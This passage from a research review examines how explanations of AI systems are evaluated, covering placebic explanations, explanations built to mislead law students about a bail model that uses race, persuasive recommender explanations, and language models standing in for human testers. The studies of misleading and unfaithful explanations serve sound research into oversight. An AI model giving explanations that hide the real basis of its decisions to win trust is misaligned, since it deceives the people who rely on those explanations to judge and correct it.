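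Besides paying testers, researchers may need to get ethics approval and check their materials. Towers and colleagues had to get approval from their university's ethics board. Gaube and colleagues were exempt from a full ethics review, but they had a panel of three radiologists select candidate X-rays and six others try out the materials before the experiment. A pilot can be much cheaper with lay testers. Ten at £5 each would cost £50, and they might reveal that the instructions are confusing before the researcher pays for the other 100.

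Researchers also pay for data they can't use. Gaube and colleagues excluded two of their eight X-rays, and with them a quarter of the diagnoses, because one showed nothing abnormal for an arrow to point to and the other had a technical fault. Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 experts and 40 novices but kept 30 of each after removing people who had answered very few questions. A researcher who needs 212 usable testers and expects to lose a quarter of those recruited should recruit about 283.

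Towers and colleagues paid £500 for about 24 hours of testers' time. They almost certainly spent longer training the agents, generating the explanations, designing the survey and analysing the answers, so cheaper testers, such as language models, would reduce only part of the total cost.

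## Do people prefer persuasive explanations to transparent ones?

Herman (2017) argues in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that people in general may approve of the wrong explanations. If they do, using more testers, or better ones, won't help.

Herman distinguishes two strategies for producing explanations, descriptive and persuasive. A descriptive explanation matches the system as closely as its form allows. For example, if the form is a decision tree with fewer than ten levels, the descriptive explanation is the tree of that size that best imitates the system. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or ways of thinking. Herman counts ordinary simplification as persuasive, so a persuasive explanation need not be dishonest.

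The argument runs as follows:

1. People understand and trust an explanation more readily when it fits what they already expect.
2. Some of their expectations are wrong.
3. Tests with people will therefore sometimes favour an explanation that fits a mistaken expectation over one that fits the system.
4. Researchers publish the methods that score highest, and other researchers copy them without necessarily knowing what earned the scores.
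5. Over time, methods come to suit people's expectations, and nobody has decided how much accuracy to give up in return.

Suppose a lender's program refuses applicants because of the district they live in, but testers expect it to decide by income. They will probably find an explanation that mentions income clearer and more believable than an accurate one that mentions the district. If a journal publishes the method that produced the income explanation and rejects the other, the next team will start from the published method.

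This position paper reports no experiment, and Herman states much of the argument conditionally. Herman says that studies have shown the first step but does not name any. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) provides some support for it. In an image classification experiment, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to humans. A developer who honestly explained an accurate system that used unfamiliar features could therefore make it look less accurate than it was.

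The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because many methods were never tested on users, so users' approval can't have selected them. However, researchers often publish case studies instead, and these also favour explanations that fit expectations, though the researchers' own rather than users'.

### Is a preference for simplicity a bias?

Xiong and colleagues' complaint that people favour simple explanations is narrower than Herman's argument. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) make a similar complaint in their survey of the field, *Explaining Explanations*, where they attribute to Herman the warning that human evaluations are strongly biased towards simpler descriptions and can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. But Herman writes that fitting a user's mistaken expectations can make an explanation more complex. Testers who expect a lender to weigh income,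 employment and credit history might well distrust a true explanation that mentions only the district.

Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations by interpretability, meaning whether people can understand them, and completeness, meaning how accurately they describe the system. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse to design one that hides undesirable features of the system. They want systems to offer more detailed descriptions alongside simple ones, and researchers to judge a method at every level of detail.

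These invented figures for three explanations of the soldier show why that helps.

| Rules in the explanation | Share of the soldier's moves the rules get right | Testers' hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | 92% | 84% |
| 40 | 99% | 65% |

Testers who prefer three rules to 40 choose sensibly, because they can't use the longer list. If they also prefer three rules to ten, they lose seven percentage points. A researcher who tested only the shortest and longest versions would miss this loss.

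Real experiments also suggest that simplicity can help. In the StarCraft II experiment, people predicted the AI's output best with the short causal explanations, though not significantly better than with the detailed ones. In the apartment experiment, they predicted it best with the visible two-feature model.

Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, warn that pursuing satisfaction too far can produce explanations that persuade users without interpreting the system. They therefore list fidelity separately from "persuasibility", but their definition of persuasibility covers both satisfaction and comprehension. To detect Herman's problem, a researcher also has to measure satisfaction and comprehension separately.

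### Reasons that carry no information

Researchers can test whether people respond to the content of an explanation by giving some of them a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but tells them nothing new. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed when she said she had to make copies, which told them nothing new.

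*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten read placebic ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten read real explanations of how the app used the details to work out her calorie and nutritional needs, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

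| Number of participants out of ten who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues did not test their results for significance because the groups were small. The difference in trust between the placebic group and the group without explanations is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .005 by Fisher's exact test), but the difference in salads could be (p ≈ .09).

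The placebic text also contained some content, a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so this promise may have influenced them more than the form of the sentence did.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran a larger experiment that also tested what people had learned. They divided 189 Americans into three equal groups and asked them to choose the best ages for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. An online calculator supplied the right answers, so the task in effect tested whether people could predict the calculator's answers.

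All participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group also read informative explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another group read placebic explanations saying, for example, that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. Everyone then did ten new cases without explanations.

People who read the informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group (p = .0025) and 2.87 years for the group without explanations (p = .073). The informative group also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either other group. The placebic explanations produced no improvement over having no explanation.

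Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale (equivalence test, p = .048). This is good evidence that people can like an agent just as much when its explanations teach them nothing.

This is weaker evidence that people can't tell the difference. Two of the three statements about the agent were about whether people enjoyed it or enjoyed working with it. The informative explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher (p = .091) on three other statements, which were about whether the explanations had helped and given insight. An experiment of this size would detect a real difference that large only about 40% of the time.

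Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful also tended to make smaller errors on the test (correlation −0.32). But participants saw their errors during the test and rated the explanations afterwards, so they may have been judging their own success.

Shymanski and colleagues expected placebic explanations to please people more than no explanation, but found no significant difference in satisfaction with the practice session (p = .61). Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite of a placebo effect in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, which asked people whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

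In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the placebo was an explanation that a language model had written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the matching explanation and 45.8% with the placebo, and none of these differences was significant. Average confidence rose from 3.81 without an explanation to 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the placebo. The matching explanation increased confidence without clearly improving accuracy, and having any explanation at all may have been enough to cause that increase.

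Empty explanations sometimes raise trust or confidence and sometimes don't. Researchers can't predict which will happen, so Eiband and colleagues recommend that experiments include a placebic group, which receives empty explanations. If the only control group receives no explanations, researchers can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or to receiving one at all.

### Explanations built to mislead

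In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built explanations to make people trust a bad model. They first asked 47 law students which facts a court should consider when deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The students most strongly rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and missed court dates included.

The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. They wrote three sets of rules that gave almost the same outputs as the model but mentioned different facts. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of these three sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

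| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Same output as the model | Would deploy it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but a difference between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The instructions had also warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

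The rules could leave out race and still imitate the model because other facts in the data are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the imitation can be perfect. Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, but the explanation gives the condition as x₁ being at least zero. The explanation predicts every output correctly but uses the wrong number. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this perfect fidelity because they measure fidelity by comparing outputs. The explanation lacks fidelity in the sense used in this report because x₁ has no influence on the model.

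Herman worries about researchers who drift towards pleasing explanations without meaning to, whereas these researchers intended to mislead. But a developer could easily end up with the explanation in the bottom row by accident, if she generated many explanations that imitate her model equally well, showed them to lawyers and kept the one they trusted most.

The students were judging the model, not the explanation, and those who learned about race and gender were right to reject it. The experiment therefore shows that a researcher who uses trust to measure the quality of explanations may rate an explanation highly because it hides a fault. It doesn't show that people prefer misleading explanations when they know the truth. In a small follow-up, only one of six other students trusted the model when they could explore different explanations of it, for instance by asking how it treated defendants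 of different races.

### Recommender systems

Systems that recommend films or products are a useful comparison because their owners often want explanations to persuade. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers and treats persuasiveness and transparency as separate aims. A persuasive explanation makes users more likely to click or buy, which benefits the seller, while a transparent one shows how the system works, which mainly helps its designers. These aims can conflict because an explanation that promotes sales may have to emphasise attractive product features that played little part in the recommendation.

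Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, collected 147 responses and measured persuasion in two ways. Participants rated a film from 1 to 5 after seeing only an explanation of why the system had recommended it, then rated it again after reading detailed information about it. A higher first rating meant the explanation had made the film seem better than the details did. Participants also rated how persuasive and how transparent they found each type of explanation.

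| Explanation | First rating minus second | Felt persuasiveness | Felt transparency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of the film | 0.30 | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| Share of users who rated it highly | 0.11 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Average rating from similar users | 0.10 | 3.30 | 3.14 |
| User's situation, such as mood and weather | −0.01 | 3.24 | 3.26 |
| Director or actors | −0.02 | 3.20 | 3.46 |
| Similarity to films already watched | −0.18 | 3.52 | 3.42 |

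People called the similarity explanation the most persuasive and the average rating the least, but the similarity explanation raised their first rating least and the average rating raised it most. Across the six types, the rank correlation between measured and felt persuasiveness is −0.77. Six types are too few to rule out chance (p ≈ .10), and the differences in how much each type raised the first rating were not significant. What people call persuasive may differ from what influences them, but this experiment does not establish that it usually does.

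The first measure also detects only overselling. An explanation that persuaded someone to watch a film she would love could score zero, because the details would confirm her first impression.

The transparency scores have a different problem, since they measure only how transparent people found the explanation. The system did use the viewer's situation to choose films, yet people rated the explanation that mentioned it no more transparent than one that gave only an average rating, which reveals very little about how the system works. The situations were imaginary and randomly generated, which may have made this explanation seem odd. Even so, to find out whether an explanation is transparent, researchers have to compare it with the system as well as ask users.

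### When explaining makes people less willing to agree

A developer who only wants people to follow an AI's advice may do better by hiding its reasons. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, use a mathematical model of a decision-maker who weighs evidence rationally to show how this can happen. In their main example, a doctor sees no sign of disease, but an AI recommends a positive diagnosis. The AI may have detected something she overlooked, or it may have judged the same evidence differently.

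If the AI shows its reasons, the doctor can tell which of these happened. An overlooked sign always changes her mind, because the basic model assumes that neither she nor the AI ever sees a sign that isn't there. A difference in judgement changes her mind only if she has little enough confidence in her own. If the AI shows only its recommendation, she has to average over the two possibilities:

P(disease) = P(overlooked) × P(disease | overlooked) + P(judgement) × P(disease | judgement)

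Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that she overlooked a sign and a 40% chance that the two of them differ in judgement. Disease is 80% likely in the first case and 30% likely in the second, so its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. This is above one half, so she accepts the recommendation every time. If she could see the reasons, she would reject it in the 40% of cases where they differ in judgement.

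However, seeing the reasons would make her more accurate. She would be right 76% of the time (80% when she had overlooked a sign and 70% when she trusted her own judgement), compared with 60% if she always agreed. Li and colleagues also find that hiding the reasons usually lowers accuracy when the doctor's only aim is to be right.

The exception Li and colleagues emphasise is a doctor who cares about her reputation. If following the AI makes her look less skilled, she may reject good advice that visibly contradicts her judgement. Hiding the reasons can then improve her decisions. The result also depends on the kinds of mistake people make. If doctors and the AI never missed a sign but sometimes saw one that wasn't there, hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive. Li and colleagues cite field studies of drug recommendations and stock management in which people complied more when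 they received less explanation, but these studies don't show that the model's mechanism was the cause.

A researcher who measures only how often people follow the AI could therefore prefer an empty explanation, or none, to a truthful one.

### Can prediction tests expose a false explanation?

A convincing but false explanation should make testers who believe it predict an AI's decisions less accurately. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this idea to test language models' explanations of their own answers. An observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly changed question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. This test is more demanding than asking whether the explanation sounds right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations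 of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

But a false explanation can also produce a high hit rate, just as the player who took the hunter for a guard predicted most of its moves. Suppose the lender's program refuses everyone who lives in a certain district and approves everyone else, while the explanation says that it refuses people who earn less than £25,000. The last 100 applicants were as follows:

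| | Below £25,000 | £25,000 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in the district | 48 refused | 2 refused |
| Lives elsewhere | 2 approved | 48 approved |

If a tester believes the explanation, they will be wrong about only four of the 100 applicants. If the researcher picks 20 applicants at random for the test, there is about a 40% chance that it will include none of those four and the tester will get every answer right.

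The explanation's error still matters to a low earner in the district who finds a better-paid job, reapplies and is refused again. It also matters to a regulator who wants to know whether the lender discriminates by neighbourhood.

Counterfactual questions can expose the false explanation. The researcher takes any of the 96 applicants for whom the explanation led to a correct prediction, moves that applicant into or out of the district without changing her income, and asks the tester what the program will decide. The tester expects the decision to stay the same, but it changes every time, so she gets all of these questions wrong.

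A researcher who doesn't suspect that the district matters can change each feature in turn, but the bail data had 37 features, so that would take at least 37 questions about each defendant. Even then, she could miss features that matter only in combination. She could ask fewer questions by having a computer change the features first, then asking testers only about those that altered the output. It is therefore harder for a misleading explanation to earn a high hit rate than a high rating, but hit rates avoid Herman's problem only if the researcher chooses the cases well.

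### Faithful first, adapted second

Herman suggests two ways to keep control of the trade-off. One is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation method tries to minimise, by adding a term such as:

C × Σ (y_user(xᵢ) − y_expl(xᵢ))²

Here y_user(xᵢ) is the output the user expects in case i, y_expl(xᵢ) is the output the explanation predicts, and C is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the user trusts her own judgement over the explanation. The term pulls the explanation towards her expectations, more strongly when C is higher. This makes the concession to her explicit, but Herman acknowledges that finding out what users expect takes a lot of resources, that any characteristic left out of the formula can still cause bias, and that formulas that combine several objectives are hard to optimise.

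The other suggestion is to build the explanation in two steps. The researcher first makes it as faithful as its form allows, and only then adapts it to the people who will use it. In Herman's example, the researcher fits a decision tree that turns out to be 40 levels deep, too complex for anyone to follow, and then removes everything below the tenth level. She can evaluate the first step with metrics that don't need human testers, and use testers only for the second.

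This would reduce the cost of testing and show how much accuracy is lost with each concession to users. However, the first step depends on the quality of the metric. The misleading bail explanations gave the same output as the model more than 97% of the time, so comparing outputs would not have ruled them out. The researcher also has to check what happens when she changes the features included in the explanation and those left out.

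The second step can bring back the original problem, because if she cuts the branches users dislike, she may remove the ones about race. Cutting at a fixed depth avoids choosing branches by what users like, but it can still remove an important rule below the tenth level. She should therefore repeat the fidelity tests on the shortened tree before showing it to anyone, and tell users what she left out.

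## Can language models stand in for human testers?

Researchers ought to retest an explanation every time they shorten or reword it, but the cost of human testers soon limits how many versions they can try. An LLM simulator, a large language model that takes the human tester's place in a prediction test, could remove that limit. It reads some examples and an explanation, then predicts what the AI system will do in new cases.

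Simulators have advantages besides price. They can answer thousands of questions without the effects of fatigue, and they can start each one with no memory of the last, so earlier explanations can't affect later answers. Another researcher who runs the same model on the same questions should get nearly the same results. A simulator's hit rate, unlike a masking score, can also be used to compare a list of feature weights with a written reason.

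All this is useful only if the explanations that help the simulator also help people.

### Training a model to do the tester's task

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes an early version of the idea, called SimEvals, that doesn't use a language model. For each kind of explanation, the researcher trains a separate machine-learning model on examples of the testers' questions with the right answers. The model receives the same information a tester would see, and the researcher measures its accuracy on new questions. If the model can't find the answer even after training on a thousand examples, the explanation probably doesn't contain the answer, and people are unlikely to find it either.

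The researchers compared these trained models with people on three tasks. The first was predicting a network's output, for which they used Hase and Bansal's published results on the income data. For the other two, they recruited 80 crowd workers per task, 20 for each kind of explanation. In one, workers judged whether raising a particular feature would raise the output, and in the other, whether missing ages in the training data had been replaced with the average age. GAM, in the table, is a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves serve as the explanation.

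| Task | Explanation | Trained model | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Find the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

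The trained models' results matched people's on the large differences between explanations but not on the small ones. On the second task, LIME was about 35 points ahead of every other explanation for the trained models and more than 20 points ahead for people. Among the other conditions, the trained models did best with SHAP and worst with no explanation, while people did best with no explanation and worst with SHAP, though the differences between people's scores were not significant. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between trained models may not carry over to people, and they offer SimEvals as a way to choose which explanations to test in a user study, not as a replacement for one.

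The comparison is weakest for the first task, because the trained model saw an explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict, whereas human testers in Hase and Bansal's forward test did not. The human figures also include answers from the counterfactual test.

### Language models that predict other answers

A language model can read a written reason and answer test questions without being trained on each kind of explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used this ability to test whether someone who reads a language model's reason for one answer can predict its answers to related questions. They call this property counterfactual simulatability.

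In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

Chen and colleagues score an explanation on precision and generality. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Another language model writes related questions about whether sparrows, gulls, penguins and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so the researcher drops that question. It implies "yes" for the other three. Precision is the share of these n questions on which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer:

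precision = (1/n) × Σ 1[implied answer = actual answer]

If the model answers that sparrows and gulls can fly but penguins can't, the precision is 2/3. The penguin answer is correct, but it counts against the explanation because it contradicts the rule in that explanation.

Generality measures how varied the remaining questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions

One of the similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in the pair, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can gulls fly?" share one word out of three, as does every other pair here, so each pair's similarity is 1/3 and the generality is also 2/3. An explanation that settled questions on more varied subjects would score higher.

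The researchers used two sets of questions. One, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and the other has questions about which of two replies to an online post people preferred. Three crowd workers judged what each explanation implied about each related question, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

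| Agreement between | StrategyQA | Preferred replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, which is the best evidence in these studies for using a language model in their place. But people did not agree very well, especially about the preferred replies. In one case, a model compared average lifespans to decide whether a monkey would outlive a human. Some people thought this explanation implied how the model would compare turtles with sharks, while others thought it implied nothing about them because it gave no lifespan for either.

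After this check, the researchers used GPT-4 as the only tester for the preferred replies. GPT-4 therefore judged its own explanations as well as GPT-3's, and its own scored 6.5 points higher on precision on average. This lead could come from bias towards its own explanations, or from GPT-4 filling gaps in them with knowledge that human readers lack. However, GPT-4's explanations also led by 5.5 points on StrategyQA, where people were the judges, so the advantage is probably real.

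On StrategyQA, precision averaged about 80%. People also rated how plausible each explanation was, and these ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012). But the experiment had no condition without explanations, so the 80% precision does not show that the explanations helped.

### People and simulators on the same questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing condition, a prediction made without the explanation. Their testers saw a StrategyQA question, a model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicted the model's answer to the changed version. They then saw the model's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. The researchers changed each question in seven ways, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, swapping "all" for "some", or adding a relevant fact.

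In the human study, 28 volunteers answered 700 questions, 100 for each of the seven kinds of change, first without and then with explanations by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, or about 15 more right answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for this gain would run from about −3 to 7 points. The true interval could be narrower because the comparison is within the same questions, but the second look at each question could also have contributed to the gain. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

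Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve predictions for people as well as language models. The evidence for people is weak, and their jump in confidence looks more like the persuasion Herman worried about. One participant reasoned that since the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite the comparison as an example of a plausible detail that distracts people without helping them predict the model's answer.

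The simulators appeared to gain much more. Averaged over explanations from three models, a weaker simulator's accuracy rose by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. These averages aren't directly comparable with the two-point gain because they come from a larger set of questions than the human study used. The scoring may differ too. The paper reports how often the simulators guessed, so they could evidently decline to answer. Without explanations, the weaker one was right on only 40.5% of the questions with an added fact, below the 50% expected from random guessing. If refusals counted as wrong, an explanation could have raised its score just by making it answer more often.

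On questions that people also answered, the simulator made the same prediction as the human tester 60.1% of the time without an explanation and 59.1% with one. If both said "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and 60% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.2. This is far below GPT-4's agreement with people in the 2023 experiment, but the tasks differed. In 2023, people judged what an explanation implied and could say that it implied nothing, whereas here they had to guess what a model would answer. A simulator may read an explanation as people do and still guess differently when the explanation doesn't imply an answer.

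### Feature weights or written reasons

The same researchers used only simulators in a second experiment, reported in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three small language models answered questions about a passage of text. Sometimes the passage did not contain the answer, and the model was supposed to say so. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions.

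Some of the explanations were feature attributions put into words. A program altered parts of the passage to find which sentence or word most affected the model's answer, and the result was reported in a fixed template. A language model rewrote some of these reports as more fluent sentences. The models wrote the other explanations themselves, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a reason after it. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

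| Explanation | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason written afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential parts, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning also ranked first when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulator for Llama's answers. In the January experiment and in the work by Chen, Zhong and others, it had no clear advantage over an explanation written after the answer, so the result may depend on the type of question.

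It is also unclear how much the reasoning revealed about the model that wrote it. When Hong and Roth gave the simulator Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. That would help anyone answer the question, whichever model they were trying to predict.

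Readable wording may also help simulators less than it helps people. In the search-and-rescue experiment described earlier, people predicted an agent's moves better from a readable account than from a list of the same facts. Here, rewriting the explanations fluently produced much smaller gains than quoting the most influential sentence. The rewriter had to fit everything into one short sentence and may have lost details. But a language model can also read an awkward list more easily than most people can, so a researcher who relied on one might discard an improvement in wording that people need. No human testers took part, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely the simulator's results match human understanding.

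### ConSim

The largest experiment of this kind, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), used simulators to rank methods for explaining text classifiers. One of the classifiers predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The explanations use concepts, which are patterns in the classifier's internal activity that a method tries to describe in words. For example, a concept that counts towards "dentist" might be described as "dentistry, teeth, board-certified".

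The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts behind each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and ran 24,560 combinations of classifier, data set, explanation method and other settings for about $7. Each combination had 20 predictions, for a total of roughly 490,000 answers. At the rate Towers and colleagues paid their testers, that many answers would have cost about £150,000.

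Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall, and two older methods, PCA and SVD, ranked below having no explanation. Two other simulators, both versions of Google's Gemini, ranked the methods in nearly the same order on a subset of the settings, so the result did not depend on one simulator. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation between simulators and people, but acknowledge that there is no proof that human testers would produce a similar ranking.

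When the simulator had the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference to its score. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they also ran the test with the names hidden, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. Explanations then clearly improved its score.

### How simulators can do without the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on ConSim, examined both versions of the test more closely. They repeated it with newer simulators, more data sets and two more types of explanation, feature attributions and written rationales. They broadly reproduced the original ranking with Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, then examined what the scores meant.

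The texts were chosen so that the classifier had labelled half of them correctly and half wrongly, so a simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet simulators given only the task description and the class names, without examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several data sets.

To score 0.7, a simulator has to match many of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose there are 100 texts, of which the classifier labelled 50 correctly and 50 wrongly. The simulator needs 70 matches, and at most 50 can come from the correct labels. At least 20 must come from the 50 errors, which is 40% of them. In general:

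score = (share of correct outputs matched + share of errors matched) / 2

A score of 0.7 means that the share of correct outputs the simulator matched and the share of errors it matched add up to 1.4. Neither share can be more than 1, so the simulator matched at least 40% of the errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it must have matched 50% of the errors.

The simulator had no information about this classifier, so it must have reached the same wrong labels independently. A biography of a psychologist that mostly describes lecturing could easily lead both to answer "professor". Some of the "errors" may also be sensible answers that both gave to texts the data set mislabels. Either way, the simulator can score well without learning anything about the classifier from an explanation.

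On a set of film reviews, the simulators failed in a different way, by judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's labels. Given only the class names, all four labelled the reviews correctly more than 90% of the time, but across all versions of the test their predictions matched the classifier's only 45% to 53% of the time.

With the names visible, explanations changed the scores little. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally added one to three percentage points, and written rationales did not reliably add anything. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the score. Even very different explanations could score the same. In a test on dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both averaged 0.712, although SVD described the main concept for dentists as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" and marked it as counting against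 that class, while the other method gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and marked it as counting in favour.

Telling the simulator explicitly to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally made the scores worse.

### Hiding the names creates another shortcut

To test the version with hidden names, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that just names the class. In the biographies test, it links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon", so the simulator can classify the texts itself, as before. The explanation contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons or when it makes mistakes.

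This explanation beat every other concept method when the names were hidden. On average, it scored 2.2 points above the best real method and 13.8 points above no explanation. When the names were visible, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points, which was not significant. Some of the gain ConSim found with hidden names may therefore have come from explanations that helped the simulator decode the labels. Replacing the class names inside the explanations would not solve this, because words such as "scalpel" and "operation" would still reveal which class is "surgeon".

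Human testers would probably use the same shortcut, since anyone who learns that Class_0 means "surgeon" can look for surgeons. The flaw is in the test as much as in the simulator, and researchers who hide class names from human testers should include the same check.

These results don't show that simulators ignore explanations, as Poché and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the gains were small but statistically significant, and the clearest came from a data set with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The explanations may also have contained little that the simulator could not work out without them, in which case a small gain would be the correct result. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and did not reason before answering, so larger models might use explanations better. Larger models might also be better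 at the task before seeing any explanations, and so might gain less from them. In the January experiment, the stronger simulator gained only about half as much from explanations as the weaker one.

The critique had no human testers either, so it can't show whether people would have gained more from the same explanations.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for future tests:

- Include more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.
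- Include an explanation that only reveals the labels, as a baseline.
- Use several simulators, prefer better ones and report the results for each separately.
- Repeat the test with enough random selections of texts, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Use new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The first recommendation is not enough on its own, because the researcher still has to compare each score with the simulator's score without an explanation. If 80% of the test cases are errors, a simulator that always gives the correct label scores only 0.2, but one that matches every correct output and 40% of the errors scores 0.52 without an explanation.

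### Using a simulator to screen explanations

A researcher with 20 versions of an explanation could use a simulator to choose a few for a human study. She should first check that its predictions depend on the content of the explanations. If the task is to predict the soldier's moves, a language model may predict the guard well without any explanation, because it was probably trained on many stories in which soldiers protect villagers. The hunter, which attacks the nearest skeleton and leaves the villager behind, is a better test because its behaviour is less expected.

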